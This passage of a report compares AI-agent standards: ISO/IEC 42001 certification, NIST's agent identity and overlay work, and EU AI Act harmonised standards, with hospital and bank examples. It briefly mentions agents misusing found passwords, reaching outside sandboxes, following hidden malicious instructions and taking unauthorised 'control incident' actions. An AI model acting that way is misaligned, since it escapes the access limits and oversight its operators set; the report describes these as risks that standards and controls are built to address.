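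Agent tests could help the hospital choose a realistic error rate. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (2026) proposes measuring how often an agent takes unsafe actions, whether it waits for confirmation and whether people can interrupt it. It also proposes using the results in functional safety analysis.

The bank would have to adapt the method more. Functional safety defines harm as injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, and an applicant wrongly refused a loan may suffer none of these. The bank could still list hazards and separate its safeguards from the agent, but it would have to define harm for itself and decide how many wrong refusals are tolerable.

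## What does ISO/IEC 42001 require, and what does a certificate say about an agent?

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a management-system standard for any company or public body that provides or uses products or services involving AI, whatever its size or sector. It starts from the organisation, whereas functional safety standards start from a hazard. According to the Estonian standards body EVS, it follows the pattern of ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment and ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. A company that already uses one of those standards can therefore handle AI through the same policies, meetings and audits.

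In March 2026 the European standards body CEN adopted ISO/IEC's text without changes. Adoption alone brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### From scope to internal audit

An organisation that wants to conform works through these steps:

1. It works out its role towards each AI system, such as provider or user, considers what the system is for, and writes down which activities the management system covers.
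2. Top management adopts an AI policy and decides who is responsible for what.
3. The organisation sets criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. It then identifies risks and estimates their consequences and, where applicable, their likelihood.
4. It chooses controls to reduce the risks and compares them with a list in Annex A, to make sure it has missed nothing.
5. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. Designated managers approve the plan and accept the risk that remains.
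6. It assesses what its AI systems could do to individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse.
7. It monitors the results, audits itself at planned intervals, reports to top management and corrects the causes of any failure to conform.

Any organisation seeking certification must meet the clauses behind these steps, according to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*. Annex A is more flexible. Its 38 controls, in nine groups, cover subjects such as data quality, event logs, suppliers and information for users. An organisation may leave out any control it can show it doesn't need, but it must add its own where the list falls short. An agent vendor will usually have to add some, because none of the 38 deals specifically with what a system may do through its tools.

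The risk assessment focuses on the organisation's own objectives, a focus that JRC found in international AI standards. It considers consequences for individuals, but only those of risks that help or hinder these objectives. The impact assessment starts with the people affected, so it can catch what the risk assessment misses. In this respect ISO/IEC 42001 is broader than SR 26-2, which defines model risk in terms of financial consequences.

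ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard that ISO lists as published, covers how to carry out an impact assessment. It is guidance, so an auditor can't fail a company for using another method.

### One text for every sector

ISO/IEC 42001 comes from JTC 1/SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI. SC 42 identified the standard as a horizontal project in 2022, according to its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). The standard addresses individual sectors in about two pages, in Annex D, which gives examples such as health, transport and finance and explains how to combine the standard with other management-system standards. A medical device maker, for instance, would keep using ISO 13485 alongside ISO/IEC 42001.

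Annex D adds no thresholds, conditions or evidence, so it is not a sector profile. The standard fits every sector mainly because it defines risk very loosely, as the "effect of uncertainty", good or bad. A note lets an organisation use its own sector's definition instead. In the running example, the hospital could use the harm-based definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, while the bank could count mainly financial losses. Both could conform while ranking the same agent's failures quite differently. Each choice is reasonable, but nobody could then compare the two certificates as evidence about risk.

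### Who issues the certificates

Private certification bodies, rather than ISO itself, inspect companies, as the think tank CEPA explains. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. The UK Accreditation Service accredited its first ISO/IEC 42001 certifier, the British Standards Institution, in January 2026, about two years after the standard came out.

Certifiers of management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. For AI, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC 42006, 2025) adds requirements, including on auditors' competence. These are needed because an auditor whose experience is in factory quality may not know what to ask about a language model.

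The auditor first reviews the documents and decides whether the company is ready, then returns to check that staff do what the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit at least once a year. Auditors look at samples, so a clean report doesn't mean every record was in order.

### What an auditor would see at the vendor

Suppose the vendor in the running example applies for a certificate. The details here are invented:

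| What the auditor examines | What the vendor might show | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Development, sale and support of the agent product | How another company trained the model, and what instructions each customer writes |
| Risk criteria | A rule that the agent takes no irreversible action without approval | Whether the hospital would call the same actions irreversible |
| Risk register | An entry for malicious instructions hidden in a document | How often such an attack would succeed |
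| Impact assessment | A page each on patients, loan applicants and software users | Whether it fits the patients at this hospital |
| Statement of applicability | Event logs included; controls on training data excluded because the vendor trains no models | Whether the logs would let the hospital reconstruct a wrong order |
| Internal audit | A finding that engineers released new instructions without a test record, and the correction | Whether those instructions made the agent worse |

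The risk register might list the risk that an agent finds a password in a shared file and uses it. The vendor responds by giving each agent its own login and having the harness block all other logins. The auditor can check that somebody is responsible for this risk and that engineers built and tested the block.

Suppose the test record shows that the block failed 3 times in 100 attempts. If the vendor's criteria allow 5 failures, the vendor conforms. A competitor that allows only 1 would have more work to do for the same certificate. Safety depends on that limit, but the vendor chooses it and the certificate doesn't show it. Medical device makers also choose their limit, but they have to defend it to a reviewer.

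Audits are also less frequent than changes to the product. The vendor must repeat its risk assessment after a significant change, but the vendor decides which changes are significant. If the model's supplier releases an update in March and the next audit is in November, the certificate remains valid for those eight months even if the agent has become less reliable.

The hospital could learn much more from the documents behind the certificate. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to make its necessary controls available to interested parties "as appropriate". The hospital could cite this requirement when asking for the statement of applicability, though the wording leaves the vendor room to refuse. A purchase contract could require the vendor to provide the statement, the relevant test results and notice of any change of model.

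### Certificates held by AI developers

CEPA lists AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM among the holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and notes that large technology companies have certified parts of their AI operations. Microsoft's compliance page for Copilot, for example, lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat as the services in scope. A customer who builds an agent on a different Microsoft service would need to find out whether another certificate covers it.

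According to AWS's *ISO 42001 FAQs*, the certificate lists the covered services. Schellman, a certifier with US accreditation, conducted the audit. AWS describes the result as independent confirmation that it is taking "proactive steps" to manage the risks and opportunities of AI, which is a fair and modest description. Anthropic has posted its certificate on its Trust Center, a public page for security and compliance documents.

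A certificate for how a company manages AI doesn't distinguish between the company's products. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, for example, Claude Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. Because Anthropic made both models, a buyer couldn't have used such a certificate to tell which was safer in this respect.

Certifying every organization in a supply chain also doesn't guarantee that anyone has tested the agent for the setting where it is used. The model developer, the vendor and the hospital could each hold a certificate without anyone having tested the agent on the hospital's own list of drugs.

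### Do certified companies do better?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good evidence of its effects, but ISO 9001 has a much longer history. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that didn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and average earnings grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but total injury costs did not.

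The matching is important because better companies may be more likely to seek certificates. In an invented example, well-run agent vendors have a 4% chance of a serious incident each year, badly run ones have a 20% chance, and a certificate changes neither figure. If 80 of 100 certified vendors are well run, but only 30 of 100 uncertified ones are, then about 7 certified vendors and 15 uncertified ones will have a serious incident in an average year. The certificate seems to halve the risk, although it has no effect. Comparing certified well-run vendors with uncertified well-run vendors would show the same 4% risk in both groups.

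Levine and Toffel couldn't directly observe which companies were well run. According to the online appendix to *Quality Management and Job Quality*, they matched companies on their estimated chance of adopting ISO 9001 in a given year, based on each company's history, including past injuries. Past injury costs had a small but statistically significant relationship with adoption, while past injury rates had no clear relationship with it.

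This method removes only differences that appear in the data, so it can't remove the influence of, say, a new chief executive who brings in both ISO 9001 and a better way of running the factory. Survival and sales are also poor measures of quality. If large customers buy only from certified suppliers, those suppliers will win orders even if their products are no better than anyone else's. Injuries are the outcome closest to safety, but the results for injuries were small and mixed, and they concern workers rather than the people who used the products.

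The evidence suggests that certified companies tend to do well, but it gives much less reason to think that a certificate would make an agent safer. A factory controls most of the process that its quality system covers, whereas an agent vendor rents the most important part of its product from another company.

A certificate can help a buyer even if its link to good management comes only from selection. In the invented example, a hospital that knows nothing else about two vendors should prefer the certified one, because it is more likely to be well run. But if a regulator made certification compulsory, badly run vendors would get certified too, and the certificate would no longer help the hospital choose. Compulsory certification would be worthwhile only if the standard itself improved how vendors work, which is the claim the evidence supports least.

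### Paperwork or responsibility?

Critics often say that management-system standards certify paperwork, and for agents this is largely correct. Like the SSDF, ISO/IEC 42001 meets only part of the criterion set earlier for horizontal standards. Auditors can agree on whether the vendor's records are in order, but they don't assess the agent itself, so no agent can fail the audit. CEPA points out that a certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT will always answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude.

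Defenders reply that the purpose of a management-system standard is to assign responsibility. Suppose a hospital discovers that its agent has been confusing two drugs with similar names. If the vendor conforms, its records should show whether it foresaw the problem, who accepted the remaining risk and what evidence they had. The vendor must then look for the cause and prevent a repeat. Without such records, the hospital and the vendor might spend months arguing about who should have checked. These duties make as much sense for a bank as for a hospital, and they still apply when a new model comes out. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video software, told CEPA that standards gave the company structure for managing AI risks, data security and privacy.

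By design, ISO/IEC 42001 gives no detailed instructions on risk management or the AI life cycle, and organisations can take these from other standards. A product standard for agents could therefore supply test methods and limits without contradicting it.

This is a good defence of the standard, but not of the way the market may use it. CEPA calls ISO/IEC 42001 "AI's first global trust mark", and buyers with no product standard will be tempted to treat the certificate as proof that the product is safe. Certification also costs money that a small vendor might otherwise spend on testing. A vendor that sells high-risk AI in Europe may have to pay twice, because the new European standard EN 18286 covers providers' specific legal obligations rather than AI management in general.

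### What SC 42 is drafting

In June 2026 ISO's list of SC 42's standards and projects contained no title that mentioned agents. Several drafts would still be useful for them:

| Project | Subject | Stage in June 2026 | Possible use for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems | Final draft | A common record of what the agent did |
| ISO/IEC 42105 | Human oversight | Final draft | Guidance on when and how people step in |
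| ISO/IEC 42007 | Designing conformity assessment schemes for AI systems | Draft ready for national bodies to vote on | Certificates for a system instead of a company |
| ISO/IEC TS 25568 | Risks in generative AI | Committee draft | A shared list of risks and responses |
| ISO/IEC TS 25570 | Assessing reliability | Working draft | Comparable measures of failure |
| ISO/IEC 25870 | Data for incident reports | Newly registered | One report format for hospitals and banks |
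| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming, or testing by simulated attack | Newly registered | Tests with malicious instructions |

The two drafts closest to publication cover matters that hardly depend on the sector. For example, a hospital and a bank both need to know which tool an agent called and who approved the step. ISO/IEC 42007 could matter most in the long run because it deals with schemes for assessing AI systems themselves. But it is a framework for designing such schemes, so someone would still have to write a scheme for agents, with tests and pass marks. SC 42 is also preparing guidance on implementing ISO/IEC 42001. This guidance, numbered 42003, had only just entered the programme.

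SC 42 has already published a specification on the controllability of automated AI systems. It decided to put that project to a vote in 2021, before language models could do much office work through software tools.

The committee's programme also includes some sector work, such as healthcare terminology, unwanted bias in healthcare AI, and a report on what standards financial services need for AI. Other ISO committees are writing their own AI documents. The new projects and proposals that ISO (2026) listed in August cover AI in tourism data, space systems and uncrewed aircraft. One proposal, ISO/NP 26983, does mention agents. Its title is "Governance Framework for Managing Agent Trustworthiness", which doesn't specify AI agents. It comes from the committee on distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and reached the voting stage on 7 August.

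A dedicated standard for agents from SC 42 would probably take years. The committee set up an advisory group on an AI management-system standard in October 2019, approved the project a year later and published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Most of the proposals in ISO's August list have a 36-month schedule. On that schedule, if SC 42 approved a project on agents in December 2026, it would produce the standard at the end of 2029.

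## What is NIST writing for agents, and is it horizontal?

NIST has several projects on agents, almost all of them horizontal, while ISO/IEC's committee on AI had none in June 2026. NIST is part of the US Commerce Department and has no power to regulate AI companies. It publishes guidance and worked examples that others may adopt. Its work on agents so far mostly concerns which agent is acting, on whose behalf, and what it can access.

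### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars:

1. Help industry develop standards for agents, and strengthen US leadership in international standards bodies.
2. Support open-source protocols, the common rules that let agents and other software exchange requests.
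3. Carry out research on agent security and identity.

Under the first two pillars, other people write the standards and NIST helps them. The main aim is adoption, because NIST fears that companies will hold back from using agents if they can't rely on them or connect them to other systems. This aim favours work on problems every buyer shares, such as logins, over harms that only one sector understands, such as a wrong dose for a child.

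NIST began by asking for comments on a request for information on agent security, due by 9 March, and on a concept paper on identity, Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), due by 2 April. CAISI also planned listening sessions from April on barriers to AI adoption in particular sectors, including health care, finance and education. These sessions are the most sector-specific part of the initiative, but they were meant to find out what stops a hospital from using agents, not how safe an agent must be before a hospital should use it.

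### What came back

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a conference talk (Galluzzo, 2026), reports that the identity paper received more than 600 formal responses. The responses shaped plans for a demonstration project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products. They also supplied much of the material for a post NIST published in August.

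Respondents to both documents raised problems that apply across sectors. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used login standard, warned that users and agents expect detailed control over access, but the systems meant to provide it are still maturing. Two industry coalitions asked for durable logs and a clear distinction between what a person intended and what the agent did (Kotz, *Cybersecurity Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*).

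The respondents were not a neutral sample. The OpenID Foundation's members include security vendors, and companies that sell identity systems have reason to see agents as an identity problem. They are still right, because a hospital that can't tell whether an agent or a nurse changed a record will struggle to investigate anything else about the change.

### Why NIST now writes "SI"

This work appears under two sets of names. On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. By October, CAISI was signing documents as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, so this was at least its third name. NIST has not changed documents it published before the order.

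Despite the new word, the documents also cover ordinary systems. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, notes that "superintelligence" typically refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. But NIST now writes about "predictive SI", a category that would include a bank's machine-learning credit score. Some agencies still write "AI", Giella reports, as do ISO/IEC and the European Union. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Until a definition is settled, a buyer who cites a NIST document in a contract would do well to define the term there.

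### Giving an agent its own identity

NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, explains why it is a bad idea for people to give an agent their own password, as many do. If the agent signs in as a loan officer, the bank's records show the agent's actions as the officer's, and the agent can do whatever the officer can. The same happens when an agent runs on an employee's computer under the employee's account.

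Another shortcut is a permanent key, a long string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to a service. Developers often leave these keys in settings files and logs. A thief who copies a key that lasts a year may have up to 8,760 hours to use it.

NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. Booth and colleagues divide the job into five parts:

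| Part | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Identification | Which agent is this, and is it an agent or a person? |
| Authorisation | What may it do? |
| Delegation | On whose behalf is it acting? |
| Logging | What did it do, and with what result? |
| Data tracking | Which instructions and documents led to the action? |

Most of the technology already exists. OAuth, for example, is the standard behind many requests to let one app use another. It gives software a token, a digital pass that can limit what the holder may do and for how long. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools, uses OAuth. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

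Other bodies are extending the protocols. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents came up repeatedly at a San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. She notes that such groups have worked on the underlying problems for decades.

### How an agent sends one letter

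Suppose the bank's loan agent finds that an applicant's latest payslip is missing, so it needs to write to her. The details below are invented, but NIST discusses all the mechanisms.

1. The bank adds the agent to its directory under its own name and records which team operates it. When the bank retires the agent, it deletes the entry.
2. When the agent starts, the bank's systems give the running software a cryptographic credential that soon expires. A framework called SPIFFE does this for ordinary software.
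3. A loan officer signs in and asks the agent to complete application 4471. The bank's authorisation server issues a token that names both the agent and the officer.
4. The token allows one letter, about application 4471, through the bank's mail system, within five minutes. An extension of OAuth called Rich Authorization Requests makes this level of detail possible.
5. The mail system checks the token and asks the bank's policy software whether this officer may write to this applicant. It also checks that the sender holds a secret key linked to the token, so that a stolen copy of the token won't work by itself.
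6. The mail system sends the letter. The log records the agent, the officer, the time, the result and the documents the agent had read.

Some errors and attacks would fail at one of these checks, but others would get through:

| What goes wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent asks for another applicant's credit report | The credit system refuses, because the token doesn't cover it |
| Someone copies the token from a log | The copy fails without the secret key, and it expires within minutes |
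| The agent passes the job to a second agent, which asks for wider access | The bank refuses, if its system lets rights only shrink as they pass along |
| The agent asks the applicant for a document she doesn't need | The letter goes out, because every check succeeds |

The last row shows the limit of the whole approach, which restricts what an agent can access but doesn't check whether it uses that access well. The agent in the earlier example that mistook two weeks' pay for a month's would have passed every check here too. The log would at least let the bank trace the mistake to the payslip the agent had read.

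The example is also easier than real work, because the bank knew in advance that the agent would need to send a letter. An agent might discover halfway through a task that it needs the applicant's tax records. Booth and colleagues ask how to grant an agent only the access it needs when nobody can fully predict what that will be, and how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined from several sources. A hospital faces the same questions, so the answers belong in a horizontal standard once somebody finds them.

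### Too many requests for approval

NIST warns in the August post that people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading, which is a risk of asking a person each time the agent needs something new. Attackers already exploit this habit by flooding people with login prompts until they accept one.

Suppose the loan agent asks for approval 12 times per file and an officer handles 40 files a day. She would get 480 requests, or one a minute for eight hours. If the bank asked her to approve only the letters, at one per file, she would get 40, or one every twelve minutes, and might read each one. NIST also mentions that a person could instead approve a whole plan of actions at the start.

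The warning fits the process industry's caution about relying on operators, but NIST doesn't say how many approvals a person can handle or which actions always need one. A limit on the number of approvals would apply in every sector, since clerks and nurses both tire of repeated requests. The actions that need approval would differ by sector, because only people who know the work can say which mistakes are hard to undo.

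In October, NIST followed the post with the design principles it had promised, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The demonstration project is meant to end in a practice guide that shows how to build an example system. That should help engineers more than another set of principles, but it will leave large gaps. Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside an organisation and exclude those from untrusted outside sources, so the guide won't cover an agent that a loan applicant sends to negotiate with the bank. Their three suggested uses are everyday office work, security and software development. None is specific to a regulated sector, although the August post names financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas where proof of who did what is essential.

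### Profiles and overlays

NIST has two main ways to adapt a general document to a particular use. The first is a profile, which selects and explains the parts that matter in a given setting. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework mentions hiring and fair housing as possible subjects for profiles, so a profile can be specific to one field, unlike the Generative AI Profile.

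The second is an overlay, which is closer to a checklist. It starts from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies use. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as "fully-specified sets" of controls, with added guidance, that NIST produces by tailoring a standard baseline.

For example, one control in the catalogue requires audit records to include when an event happened, its outcome and the identity of those involved. Another requires an organisation to keep these records for a period it chooses. An overlay for agents could require each record to name both the agent and the person who delegated the task, and an overlay for banks could set the retention period. A vendor could then build one logging system for all its customers and change only the retention setting.

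An overlay suits agents better than a profile because an assessor can check compliance with it. Two assessors could agree on whether a log identifies the agent, but they might disagree about whether a company has "managed" a risk. Overlays therefore come close to meeting the criterion set earlier for horizontal standards, although an agent with a complete log can still be unsafe.

Progress has been slow. NIST published its concept paper for the AI overlays in August 2025 with five proposed uses:

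- generative AI assistants
- predictive AI
- systems with a single agent
- systems with several agents
- security controls for AI developers

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) shows that by 20 October 2026 the agency had released only an annotated outline for predictive AI, in January. Both agent overlays were still proposals fourteen months after the concept paper. NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October.

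All five overlays are organized by type of technology or user role, so none is a sector profile. They cover only security, meaning the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The controls in an overlay could stop an outsider from changing a drug order, but they would not address an order the agent got wrong.

NIST's documents could still include sector requirements. Its guide to securing industrial control systems already has an SP 800-53 overlay for factories, pipelines and similar facilities. A health or banking overlay for agents could work the same way, with the relevant regulator supplying the thresholds. Such an overlay would be much easier to write once the general agent overlay exists, so the delay hinders sector regulators too.

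### Common words for incidents and attacks

Two documents from autumn 2026 give different sectors a shared vocabulary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. On 9 November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with a comment period ending on 18 December.

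The definition of a control incident would let a hospital and a bank count the same kind of event. It covers more than computer security, since an unauthorised payment can qualify. But the agencies leave a severity scale to future work, and until one exists, two organisations may disagree about which actions are "significant". A wrong dose that an agent enters with full permission would probably not count, so medicine still needs its own categories of harm alongside the shared definition.

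The ten practices, including limiting access and notifying the government, are meant mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The agencies say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. More general guidance may follow. After a workshop in May with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update of its main guide to cybersecurity incidents among the next steps.

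### How voluntary guidance could become binding

NIST can't require private companies to follow any of this, but other bodies can, probably most quickly through federal purchasing. Federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 controls to their information systems, except national security systems, and cloud companies that sell to them go through an authorisation programme based on the same controls. Once NIST finishes the agent overlays, an agency could write them into its requirements.

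A federal veterans' hospital might insist that the vendor follow the overlay, while a private hospital would have to ask for the same protections in its contract. But keeping two versions of a logging system is expensive, so the vendor might build one product for both, which would give the private hospital those protections even if it hadn't asked for them.

Supervisors could also draw on NIST's work. The US bank regulators left agents out of their 2026 model guidance, so banks have to find good practice elsewhere. A bank that followed NIST's guidance would have an answer when an OCC examiner asks which systems its loan agent can access and when a person must step in. Guidance that examiners keep asking about can come to feel compulsory, as SR 11-7 did. A medical regulator could go further and write a NIST document into its rules, as the FDA did with ISO 13485.

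Congress has the strongest tool for giving NIST's guidelines force. In 2020 it told NIST to write security guidelines for internet-connected devices and generally barred federal agencies from buying devices that would prevent the agencies from following those guidelines. A similar law for AI agents would not require a new regulator, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. Such a law would also need finished guidelines to refer to, and NIST has yet to draft the ones that deal most directly with agents.

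## How do the European standards for the AI Act deal with agents?

The seven main European standards for high-risk AI apply to AI in general, and none is specifically about agents. By early December 2026, only one appears to have reached the final stage. The standards have a legal role from the start, through the presumption of conformity, whereas NIST's guidance becomes binding only when a buyer, regulator or legislature adopts it.

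### From Article 17 to the Official Journal

Article 17 of the Act obliges providers of high-risk AI to run a quality management system. It was the first requirement to get a harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026, which went through these steps:

1. The Commission requested AI standards in 2023, before the Act was final, under the number M/593. It later amended the request, as M/613, to fit the final text.
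2. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, gave the drafting to their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. More than 1,000 experts contribute to the committee's standards, according to Nannini and colleagues.
3. The public enquiry, in which national standards bodies and others comment on a draft, opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. It ended in January 2026.
4. CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).
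5. The Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert gives 14 October as the date the harmonised standard became applicable, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October.

The European Commission's request describes the presumption of conformity as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself, such as logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Article 17 is about the provider's organisation. Following EN 18286 is therefore a good way for a vendor to show that its quality system meets the law, but it gives the vendor no presumption that a person can stop its agent or that the agent can resist an attack.

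### What EN 18286 requires

EN 18286 applies to any organisation that provides AI systems and is "not specific to any sector", according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*. Nannini and colleagues describe the main duties in the enquiry draft. The provider must identify every legal requirement that applies to each of its AI systems and choose how to meet each one, for example by following another harmonised standard. It must also keep its documentation current, monitor each system after sale and report serious incidents.

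Suppose the vendor in the running example sells a version of its agent to an EU bank for assessing borrowers. The vendor would list the Act's requirements for that agent, including logging. It could then follow the European logging standard once the Commission has cited it, or use its own method. The vendor should also specify in its monitoring plan who investigates if the agent is later found to misread payslips, and when to notify the authorities.

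EN 18286 differs from ISO/IEC 42001 mainly in whose risk it manages. Nannini and colleagues explain that it covers risk to people outside the organisation rather than to the organisation itself. An agent that wrongly puts off one applicant in 200 might cost the vendor almost nothing and rank low in its ISO/IEC 42001 risk register. Under EN 18286, the vendor must consider what those applicants lose.

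Companies can still reuse much of their earlier work. The contents list published by DIN, the German standards body, shows annexes that compare the draft with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Nannini and colleagues write that a medical device maker can build the new requirements into its existing ISO 13485 system instead of running a second one. This is a sensible way to combine a horizontal standard with a sector one, at least for management systems.

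EN 18286 has the usual weakness of a management-system standard, since it sets no limit on how often an agent may fail. It also depends heavily on the other standards. Without them, the vendor knows which legal requirements it must meet but has to work out how on its own.

### The other standards

The table shows the latest stage of each main standard, according to the standards bodies' catalogues and Nannini and colleagues. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

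| Subject | Standard | Article of the Act | Latest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft for enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Working draft, early 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft, July 2026 |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | 10 | Working draft, early 2026 |
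| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | Working draft, early 2026 |

In April, Nannini and colleagues described the logging draft as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. The July edition, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has only "Logging" in its title. The committee has probably moved the other two subjects elsewhere, which would further delay the standard for human oversight, perhaps the hardest requirement for an agent to meet.

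### Late standards and later deadlines

The delay is partly due to the subject matter. Product standards have traditionally dealt with physical safety, and JRC found no precedent among the EU's product laws for standards that also have to protect fundamental rights. Disagreement has added to the delay. Nannini and colleagues report that the draft on risk management alone had attracted more than 400 requests for reconsideration.

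In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A standard that passed its enquiry could also skip the formal vote, and the committee would address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

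That shortcut could leave gaps in how the standards cover agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, two major surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late for the cybersecurity drafts they examined. If an expert now points out a missing attack during the enquiry, the committee might publish the standard first and fix it later. A small drafting group also makes it harder for outsiders to see who shaped the text. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to make the process more transparent.

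The EU also postponed the high-risk obligations, which were due to start in August 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), dated 8 July, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit assessment and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

Even the later dates leave little time. EN 18286 took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk management standard in spring 2027. It would cite the logging and cybersecurity standards that summer, if their July editions mark the start of the enquiry. A vendor would then have about five months to change its logs and permissions before December. Skipping the vote might save some time, but delays to the drafts that were least advanced in early 2026 could easily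 cancel out that gain.

### One product, three classifications

Suppose the vendor's agent is on sale in the EU, where the AI Act classifies it by its intended purpose:

| Customer | Likely status under the AI Act | Who assesses it before use | Other EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | High-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs outside review | A notified body | Medical device and health data rules |
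| Bank | High-risk if it assesses people's creditworthiness | The provider itself | Data protection and financial resilience rules |
| Software company | Usually not high-risk | Nobody, under the AI Act | The Cyber Resilience Act, if its code goes into products it covers |

The bank's agent is a borderline case. It prepares the file, while a separate model calculates the credit score. The bank could argue that the agent only does preparatory work, which the Act sometimes exempts, but the agent also decides which documents to ask for and which figures to enter. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on classification cover two relevant topics, human oversight and interconnected systems.

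The vendor has declared only "office and technical work" as the agent's purpose. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of such general products to exclude high-risk uses in both the contract and the software, or to design for the strictest use they can foresee. If the vendor does neither, it could take on a provider's obligations when a customer puts the agent to a high-risk use. A customer that gives the agent a new, high-risk purpose can also become a provider under the Act. A large bank might manage the paperwork, but a small clinic that merely connects a drug list to the agent could take on duties it can't fulfil.

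EU law requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide technical documentation, which gives a vendor building an agent on that model a legal basis for asking about the model's limitations. US banks and device makers mostly have to negotiate for such information. The documentation won't cover how the model behaves with a particular hospital's tools, so the vendor still has to test that.

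### Accuracy over many steps

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act measures performance through accuracy, consistency and robustness, and that these measures suit agents poorly. Robustness comes closest to the problem, but they say it is hard to achieve in practice.

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time. A hospital that saw "99% accurate" in the instructions for use might expect far fewer mistakes. The standard on accuracy and robustness should therefore require results for whole tasks.

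### Human oversight of a chain of actions

Article 14 requires effective human oversight that fits the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where it's used, but it doesn't require a person to approve every step. Nannini and colleagues distinguish between reviewing actions afterwards, intervening as they happen, and continuously monitoring the whole system. Reviewing afterwards is often enough when mistakes are easy to undo. A person or a software control must be able to stop an irreversible action with serious consequences before it happens.

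A well-designed approval step needn't stop the whole task. Suppose the loan agent plans to read a credit report, check an address, write to the applicant for a missing payslip and enter her income from it. If a loan officer must approve the letter, the agent can still read the report and check the address. Only the letter and the income entry have to wait. Nannini and colleagues recommend this approach because a control that blocks everything gives the bank a reason to remove it. The approach wouldn't stop officers from approving letters without reading them.

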